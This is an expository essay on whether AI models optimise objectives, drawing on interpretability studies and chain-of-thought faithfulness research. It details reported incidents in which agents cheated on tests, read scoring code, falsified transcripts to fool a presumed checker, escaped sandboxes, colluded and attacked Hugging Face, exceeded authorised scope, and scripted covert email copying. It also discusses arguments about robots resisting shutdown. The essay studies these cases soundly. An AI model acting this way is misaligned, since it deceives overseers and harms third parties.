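Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for more than rhymes, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. They built it by measuring how small changes in the activations affect later outputs and averaging the effect over a thousand texts.

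The researchers can also use the lens to swap one concept for another. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet answers eight, and "spider" appears in its activations even though the word isn't in the text. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to six. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. The method also confirmed that the model plans rhymes, since replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning".

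In one experiment on reward-dependent choice, researchers gave the model a list of past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. They then asked it to consider repeating or switching, and to answer with one letter. After a happy outcome, words such as "repeat" were prominent in the activations and the model chose A. After a sad one, "switch" was prominent and it chose B. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" representations reversed the choice in both cases.

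So the model represents a strategy and acts on it. But the prompt supplied the outcome and named both strategies, and the model could have chosen between them with a rule such as "repeat after a good result", without estimating what A and B would each lead to.

Gurnee and colleagues come closer to finding a represented objective in a model that researchers had trained to appease biases in reward models. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias", which suggests that the model learned concepts related to the purpose of its training. To count as a mesa-objective, however, a concept must also be what the model uses to rank its options, and a model can represent a concept without using it to choose its outputs. Because the researchers instilled the behaviour on purpose, the case also doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

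The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Before it wrote anything, words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" appeared in its activations, as did "fake" and "fictional". The model normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it did so in 13 when the researchers removed its representations of being in a test. These results could reflect a drive to avoid being shut down, but "threat" and "survival" also describe what the story is about, and a model that has learned such stories could continue one without any goal of its own.

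The lens can also fail to detect an objective. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered that the passage was in French, but still continued it in Spanish when asked to. Well-practised tasks apparently don't use the representations that the lens detects. Gurnee and colleagues accept that practised misbehaviour might not use them either, so a model could habitually please graders without the lens showing the word "reward".

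Stronger evidence would come from combining these methods with the experiments on beliefs about the grader. Researchers would have to find the model's representation of what the grader prefers, change only that, and show that the model then ranks the same options differently in many unrelated tasks. The experiments on rhymes, strategies and reward words did not do all of this.

### Search in the written reasoning

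Reasoning models also visibly compare alternatives in their chain of thought. A model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might write that 4 and 6 give 24, which is too much, that 2 and 8 give 16, which is too little, and that 3 and 7 work. This text contains candidates, a test and a choice that depends on the test. If the text actually determines the answer, the network is running a search and using its own output as working memory. However, the objective comes from the question, so it changes from one question to the next.

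Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four such habits: checking a result, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired result. They found that how much a model improves during reinforcement learning depends heavily on how much it already tends to do these things. Models that lacked the habits improved significantly after a small amount of fine-tuning introduced them, so the researchers call the habits a causal factor. This fits the finding that outcome-based training builds on what a model can already do. Gandhi and colleagues expect training to strengthen different habits for different tasks, and leave open which ones would help in creative writing, for example.

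A model can also describe a procedure it didn't follow. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. Inside the network, however, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two. Claude gave this explanation after the answer, so it could not have affected the sum, and the example doesn't show whether reasoning written *before* an answer affects it.

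### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short. They let a model write $T$ tokens of reasoning and give its answer. Then they kept only the first $k$ tokens, forced the model to answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ that it gave to the same answer. They call the average change the causal importance of the reasoning:

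$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. Here it compares two coins that land heads with probabilities $p_k$ and $p_T$. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 during the first half of its reasoning and 0.9 during the second half. With natural logarithms, its score is about 0.18. If the probability starts at 0.88 and ends at 0.9, the score is at most about 0.0005, because the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.

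Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also counted the reasoning as sufficient by itself if a stronger model, given that reasoning, reached the same answer with and without the question. Sufficiency fell on 17 kinds of puzzle. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

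The likely explanation is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without reasoning. On a task about transforming a grid of numbers, for instance, training improved accuracy while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never worked through the steps. The researchers then trained the model again to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did about five points better on average than the one that reasoned, but on the others it did 18 points worse.

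An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so it can leave a model with text that resembles a search but has no effect on the answer. The network may have learned a shortcut, or it may compare options in its activations, where the comparison is much harder to observe. However, the causal importance of the reasoning rose on countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Trying combinations is the natural way to solve it, so the written search may affect the answer when a problem calls for search. Yu and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, on puzzles that the starting model could sometimes solve. Larger models that reason for thousands of tokens about harder problems may well depend on their written reasoning much more.

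Two changes to training made the reasoning matter more. On eight kinds of puzzle where the reasoning had almost no effect, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning, leaving out the final answers. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without this step, and accuracy also improved. The researchers also added the causal importance score to the reward, which raised the score without lowering accuracy. But the score is a proxy, and a model could increase it by staying undecided until its last line, even if the earlier lines contained nothing useful. The other measure provides a partial check, because a stronger model can't work out the answer from empty reasoning. In these experiments, rewarding one measure generally improved the other.

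## Observations of deployed models and agents

Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, and companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their strongest models. Outsiders therefore learn about these models mostly from their behaviour in tests and, occasionally, in accidents. That behaviour also depends on the software around the model, which may select one of several outputs to return.

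### Selection inside commercial products

In 2025, several companies said that their most expensive reasoning modes make parallel attempts at a question. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that the Pro setting uses parallel computation at run time. Google said that in Deep Think mode, Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents on the same question and had them compare results.

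Anthropic gave more detail about its benchmark results, though not about its products. For one set of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores, it sampled 256 responses to each question and used a learned scoring model to pick one, a method known as best-of-n selection with a reward model. It said customers could not use this method. For some of Claude 4's coding scores, it made several attempts at each problem, discarded those that broke existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

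Companies usually don't disclose how many attempts a product makes at an answer, how it chooses or merges them, or what it scores them on. If the product gives a strange answer, an outsider can't tell whether the model often writes such answers or a selector picked a rare one. Agents that work on a computer for hours are easier to interpret in this respect because they usually follow a single chain of actions. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output, and the model then writes another command or submits its work.

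### Tests that a model can pass by cheating

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published a chess experiment in February 2025. The researchers gave models access to a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. Some models edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek-R1 in 11%, whereas the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

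The models that cheated unprompted had gone through outcome-based reinforcement learning for reasoning. But they were also more capable, and to edit the position, a model first has to work out where it is stored. The instruction was also ambiguous, since it asked for a win and did not forbid editing the files.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of research tasks, where it could generally read the scoring code, but in only 0.7% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. This difference is consistent with o3 optimising for its score, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its cheating was what the user had intended, it answered no all ten times. It could therefore distinguish cheating from honest work when asked, but it may not have done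 so during the tasks.

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in October 2025, removes the need to judge what counts as cheating. They altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written descriptions. No program that follows the description can pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On one version built from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. A strict instruction to stop and report any contradiction nearly eliminated cheating on short problems, but helped much less on the realistic ones. The success on short problems suggests that the model cheated partly because it treated the tests as the real statement of what the user wanted.

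By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

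| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and produces an estimate 24 times the lowest. METR also cautions that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

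GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating could still come from habit. These tests record that a model cheated but seldom show how it adapts when its beliefs about the scoring change. An accident the following month provided some evidence about that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, the flag, as proof. In a technical report, OpenAI says it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments without internet access. It says agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

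Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

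Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, because the specified flaw did not give access to the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had solved. These made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could then have earned a perfect score by submitting that flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to deceive this checker, although OpenAI was not running one. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, looked for ways to swap these in,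 and tried to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small successful falsifications.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions. The two motives overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

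The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its chain of thought and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what the agents did. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted anyone.

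### Score, task or leaky sandbox

The agents' false belief is the best evidence that they were pursuing the score. If they had only had a habit of submitting flags, they would have submitted the one they had. An agent that cared about the assigned task would have had no use for an easier target program or a falsified transcript, since neither helps to exploit the specified flaw. These agents planned around what they thought the scorer would accept, much as the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke promises depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. It is unclear what they would have submitted, because a large share of the runs stopped abruptly on 12 July.

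OpenAI also found a likely source for this behaviour in training. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing it, found a way to copy the original and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that led to the research model and found that cheating had increased as training went on.

Many agents gave up some of their own chances of a good score. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their runs, to learn something about the scorer that only other agents could use. One with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early because it reasoned that its own prospects were close to zero. Others were more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. So if these agents aimed at a score, it was not always their own. OpenAI trains its models to work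 with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes that this training carried over to the improvised board.

OpenAI gives more weight to persistence than the score-seeking explanation does. Its models rarely gave up on a task, and the longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to join the board. In one example from training, persistence went wrong without the agent deceiving a grader. The agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. It searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. The agent followed the instruction by means that nobody had authorised, and training rewarded it. The first reports on the Hugging Face attack gave a similar explanation. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break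 things".

Persistence explains why the agents kept working, but not why most of the effort before the attack went into fooling the scorer. A persistent agent could have used its whole budget looking for a legitimate solution, and some agents on the board did try to find one. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and an agent that treats passing as the task would fit both.

LeCun blames the people who ran the test. In the October interview where he said the agents did what people had asked of them, he called the incidents "totally preventable" and the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed", according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. There is good evidence that oversight was at fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test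 environments. On 27 June, for example, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using the shared system as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The other part of LeCun's explanation is hard to defend. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI's statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published with its technical report, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A leaky sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried or why they wanted to mislead a scorer.

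OpenAI found that agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software from its commercial products. This supports a weaker version of LeCun's view, in which clearer limits would have prevented most of the trouble. It also suggests that a prompt can strongly affect how agents pursue whatever they aim at.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the episode a "significant loss of control", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This concerns whether people could direct and stop the agents, so it is compatible with all of these explanations.

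### GPT-6.1 Astra and other later findings

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its authorised scope while letting it push through obstacles.

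This looks like over-persistence, since the model improved at finishing tasks and got worse at stopping. The inaccurate reports need a separate explanation, because an agent can persist too long and still describe its work honestly. A grader that relies on an agent's own description of its work might reward a false description, but OpenAI has not said whether anything like this happened. The press accounts also give no failure rates.

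Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the same base model, look for the cause, and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. If retraining the same base model removed the deceptive behaviour, that would be fairly direct evidence that the original rewards had caused it, but it would not show whether the first version had represented those rewards as a goal.

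The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. The model completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which took fewer tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that in some tests the model kept attacking after the testers had explicitly said that everything not on a list was out of bounds, so unclear instructions can't explain those runs. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not expressly forbidden. However, the usual safeguards were off, and the model may have realised that nothing in the simulation was real.

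On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it was working from), had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts. Copying the email had no obvious connection with finishing a task or passing a test, so scores and persistence don't readily explain the incident. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as suspecting, without being certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model will read. If so, the agent was applying a learned response in the wrong situation, which is closer to acting from habit than to pursuing a goal.

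### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers could rerun the impossible tasks and change one thing at a time. If they truthfully told the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, agents that aim at the score should submit the generated flag and stop, while agents that aim at the task should keep working or report that the task can't be done. If a correct report of impossibility earned full marks, agents that aim at the score should switch to writing such reports, and agents that are unable to give up should keep working. If LeCun's explanation is right, the agents will stay within limits that are clearly stated, even if they can still escape the sandbox. The British tests already count against this for GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has published the same comparison for the research model behind the July attack. OpenAI has deactivated that model, and the outside investigators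 could not run it.

None of these observations includes a control model that was not trained with reinforcement learning. To show that this training caused the behaviour, someone would have to give the same tasks to the model before and after it. A base model may be too poor at using a computer for a fair test, but saved copies from different points in training would work. OpenAI's review of its old training runs comes closest to this comparison. It shows agents probing their environment more often, and sharing information improperly on a more serious scale, as training went on. But the tasks and the agents' abilities may also have changed during training, and OpenAI chose which runs, and which parts of them, to show.

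The incidents are also a selected sample. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count does not measure how often agents behave well. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. The others might have behaved better because they had different aims, or because they had solvable tasks and never came across the board.

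Most of the information comes from the developers. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI made these disclosures in September under its own reporting framework. Outside work also depends on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

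METR has asked companies to let outside experts run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors will get access to internal resources such as saved copies of models and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR is to study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions. Assessors given copies of a model from before and after the behaviour appeared could run the missing comparison between them.

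## Arguments about what this means for risk

A system that optimises an objective is safe by construction only if three further conditions hold, and LeCun's argument depends on all of them. The objective must capture everything that matters, so that a harmful outcome always counts against a plan. The system must predict the consequences of its actions accurately. It must also be unable to violate its constraints, however much doing so would help with the task. For example, a delivery robot with a perfect objective and firm constraints can still hit a cyclist if it predicts the cyclist's path wrongly.

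### What each design provides

A language model with a reward model partly meets the requirement to account for downsides. People's ratings reflect many things that no programmer would think to list, such as tact. But a reward model is least reliable on rare responses, and selecting hard for high scores favours those responses. Its score reflects a response's consequences only if it learned to account for them in training. The score is also a single number, so a helpful tone can offset a dangerous suggestion unless a separate filter catches it.

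Outcome-based training scores actions by their real consequences, at least inside the training environment, where a program either runs or doesn't. But the verifier usually checks only whether the task was done. An agent that deletes a user's files to make a test pass gets full reward unless the verifier also checks the files. After training, no separate component predicts what an action will do, although the model may think about it in its chain of thought. The weights also contain no hard constraint on actions. Training can make an action very unlikely, but normally not impossible, and an unusual prompt may make it likely.

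LeCun's design has the advantage of including a component for each requirement, but none of the components is finished. Nobody has written the guardrail cost functions, existing world models predict less accurately further ahead, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the guardrails. The last problem is the easiest to fix, because a planner can reject any plan that it predicts will break a guardrail. But this stops only the violations it predicts. Engineers can block an agent's network access without predicting anything, but a rule against hurting people works only if the system can tell whether a plan would hurt someone.

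### Byrnes's criticism and the coffee robot

In response to LeCun's 2022 position paper setting out the design, Steven Byrnes argued that the choice of costs is the central problem and that LeCun has left it unsolved. The paper's suggested permanent costs include drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and terms meant to make the machine kind to people.

The drives worry Byrnes because they give a machine reasons to resist control. A robot that "hungers" for electricity has a reason to keep people away from its power supply. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, so it may not be possible to remove every drive. Removing them would not be enough anyway, because even a wish to design better solar cells gives a machine a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

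LeCun described the kindness terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his reconstruction, people label video of the robot's surroundings by, for example, whether the humans nearby seem happy. Programmers train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it and use it as a cost function. A machine built this way might get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes uses this example to illustrate how easily a learned cost function can give a good score to something its designers never imagined, rather than to predict this particular outcome.

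He also argues that errors can enter in two places. The cost function can be wrong about situations unlike those in its training data, and the critic, which estimates future costs, can be wrong about unusual plans. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans with low estimated costs, and the lowest estimate may be the result of an error. Suppose the guardrails detect 99% of harmful outcomes and the world model predicts 95% of them. Together they catch 94% of harmful plans. But if there are 100 harmful shortcuts and the errors are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one gets through, and a planner that favours shortcuts will choose it.

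LeCun regards freezing the cost function as a safety feature, but it creates a problem if the function takes the world model's internal representation as input. That representation changes as the machine learns, so a cost function that programmers trained on the old version may evaluate the new one incorrectly.

LeCun thinks this is much easier than Byrnes does. In the December 2025 interview on The Information Bottleneck, he discussed an example he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot fetching coffee might hurt a person who is blocking its way to the machine. LeCun said simple low-level constraints are enough to prevent this.

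He is probably right about that case. Limiting the arm's speed and force near a person requires no theory of human values, and sensors can measure these quantities directly.

In an exchange with LeCun and Bengio, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell supposes that a human may switch a robot off, and that the robot has a button that disables the human. If the only reward is for coffee, the optimal plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off. If coffee is worth 10 points and the risk is 1%, pressing the button raises the expected reward from 9.9 points to 10, so a robot that maximises reward would press it even without a survival instinct.

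A large enough penalty for pressing the button, or a hard rule against it, would stop the robot from pressing it. But the robot could still lock the kitchen door, and a limit on force wouldn't prevent that either.

So the disagreement is largely about how many such routes there are and whether a short list of rules can cover them. In a kitchen, physical limits probably cover most of the serious ones. LeCun's reply is much less convincing for agents that act by writing messages and code, because nothing like force separates their harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, the same command can delete a temporary file or the only copy of someone's thesis.

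Russell's argument assumes a machine that computes the best plan. Like the exception in Turner's essay, it therefore applies more directly to LeCun's planner than to a language model.

Byrnes sees one advantage in designs like LeCun's. A programmer knows which part holds the world model and which part estimates value, even if each is an unreadable mass of numbers, and can therefore intervene on one without changing the other. He also thinks it would be easy to make LeCun's proposal less bad, but he knows of no version that gives strong reason to expect safety.

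### Bengio's case for predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from agency itself. It treats agency as a matter of degree, determined by how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is and what actions it can take. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has little agency because they can hardly affect the world.

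The argument for greater risk is that nobody can specify a goal completely, just as nobody can write a law without loopholes, and that a capable agent will find the loopholes. Even if the specification were right, the network may learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour throughout training. And since staying in operation helps with almost any goal, the agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power makes the agent better at finding loopholes, pursuing a wrong goal and preventing shutdown.

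Bengio and colleagues think it matters little whether a system searches when it acts. In their view, a chess network that proposes a move instantly plans implicitly, while a program that explores a tree of moves plans explicitly. A language model that learned to pursue a goal in training would therefore worry them even if LeCun were right that it performs no search.

On this view, giving a language model an objective introduces the danger without any guardrails against it. LeCun would agree that the guardrails are missing, but he would add them and keep the objective.

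Bengio and colleagues also worry about ordinary language models, which are trained to imitate people. People deceive others and protect themselves, and a capable imitator may do the same. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other answers questions by estimating probabilities in light of those theories. If asked whether a drug is safe, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it is, whereas a language model predicts what someone would write.

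One proposal is to use a training objective whose single optimum is the correct probabilities given the data, so that more computing power brings the system closer to that optimum. This would reverse the pattern in the overoptimisation experiments, where optimising harder for an imperfect reward eventually made the answers worse. But the system is guaranteed to reach the optimum only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and poor data would still leave the answers uncertain.

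A predictor can also influence what it predicts. An election forecast, for example, can come true because it changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no effect. That removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast may then be wrong about the real world, where people do read it.

One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high. This is closer to LeCun's design than the dispute suggests, since both depend on an accurate model of consequences and a usable definition of harm. Repeated actions are also a problem for both. If the guardrail allows any action with a risk of up to 0.1%, an agent that takes a thousand such actions may have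 a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. And if the agent can keep proposing actions until one passes, it is searching for the guardrail's mistakes, much as LeCun's planner would.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness, which is that anyone can turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A few lines of code could automate this. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent it, but they also describe strong commercial and military pressure to build agents. A predictor without goals may therefore be safe by itself but become part of a dangerous system.

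### Four ways of running a language model

The arguments on both sides apply with different force depending on how a developer uses the objective.

| Configuration | Typical failure | Where people can inspect the objective | What limits the pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from a model without outcome training | Repeats errors and bad conduct found in its training text | In the next-token loss; there is no objective at run time | No score affects the choice of response |
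| Best-of-n selection | Returns responses that the scorer overrates | In the scorer, which developers can test and replace | The number of draws |
| Outcome-trained | Repeats exploits that earned reward, or pursues the score itself | In the grader and training records; only indirectly in the weights | The KL penalty, the length of training and what the model happened to try |
| Outcome-trained with search | Proposes more exploits, from which the search picks the best-scoring | In the run-time scorer, but only indirectly in the weights | The limits on search, which start from the already trained model |

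Combining reinforcement learning with test-time search produces more exploits than either method alone in the earlier example of a buggy test suite, where 1% of the reference model's programs are correct and 0.1% exploit the bug. Best-of-16 selection with those tests returns an exploit 1.5% of the time. Training alone, to the KL-penalised optimum at $\beta=0.25$, gives an exploit rate of 3.4%, and best-of-16 selection from the trained model gives 9%. Correct solutions become more common by the same factors, rising from 1% to 91% with both methods, so developers have good reason to combine them.

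The combination is much riskier if the run-time scorer rates exploits slightly higher than other solutions, perhaps because exploits run faster. Best-of-16 from the reference model would still return an exploit only 1.6% of the time, because the 16 samples seldom include one. From the trained model it would return one 43% of the time, because training makes exploits common enough for the search to find and the scorer then ranks them first.

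Best-of-n selection is the easiest to inspect. Its scorer is separate from the model, so a developer who finds a flaw in the scorer can fix it and the behaviour changes at once. After outcome-based training, fixing the grader doesn't change what the model has already learned. This counts somewhat in LeCun's favour, since his design also keeps its cost functions in a separate module, although a learned cost function can be as hard to interpret as any other network.

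### Better verifiers and limits on selection

If a system behaves as an optimiser of its score, the obvious measure is to improve how it is scored. In the buggy example, a second, independently written set of tests that catches nine in ten exploits would lower their share of the accepted programs from 9% to 1%. The benefit depends on the two sets missing different exploits, and it shrinks if the developer later trains the model on the second set too. Training against a better checker can also favour the exploits it misses. Most tasks have no verifier as sound as a proof checker, especially for side effects nobody thought to specify.

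A developer can instead limit how hard the system optimises. Best-of-10 sampling, which generates ten responses and keeps the one that scores highest, makes no response more than ten times as likely as it would be without selection. It therefore can't multiply the average of any non-negative measure of harm by more than ten, even if nobody has identified that harm.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee because, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* explains, it barely restricts very rare responses. Penalising the divergence works better if the reward is bounded and training reaches the optimum. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of $\beta$, no response becomes more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely, which is 55 times at $\beta=0.25$. But at the weight of 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, this maximum is $e^{1000}$, which is too large to offer any protection.

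All these limits are relative to a starting model, and they reduce the benefits as well as the risks. If the starting model writes a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, best-of-10 makes that answer at most ten times as likely, and the same limit applies to a disastrous answer. Byrnes similarly argues that penalising unfamiliar ideas might keep a planner within the range where its cost function is reliable, but that the obvious ways of doing so would cripple its ability to learn and invent.

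### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for the best way to use an imperfect score while limiting the damage it can cause. She proposed the quantiliser, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A 10% quantiliser ranks the possible actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up 10% of the probability in a reference distribution, which might describe what a human would do. It then draws one of these actions at random according to their reference probabilities.

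A $q$-quantiliser $Q$ therefore chooses any action with at most $1/q$ times its reference probability. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ does, which nobody needs to know and which is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]$$

At $q=0.1$, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference distribution. If human traders cause an average of £100 of unintended damage per decision, the quantiliser causes an average of at most £1,000. It reaches that limit if all the damage comes from actions in the top 10%. Suppose one action in a million crashes the market and earns the most money. A maximiser always chooses it, whereas the quantiliser chooses it on average once in 100,000 decisions.

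Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit on harm, but the quantiliser achieves a higher average reward. The reference model gives the three answers 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, so a 10% quantiliser returns the adequate answer half the time and the excellent one the other half. Its average reward is 1.5, compared with 1.37 for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm can achieve a higher average reward than the quantiliser.

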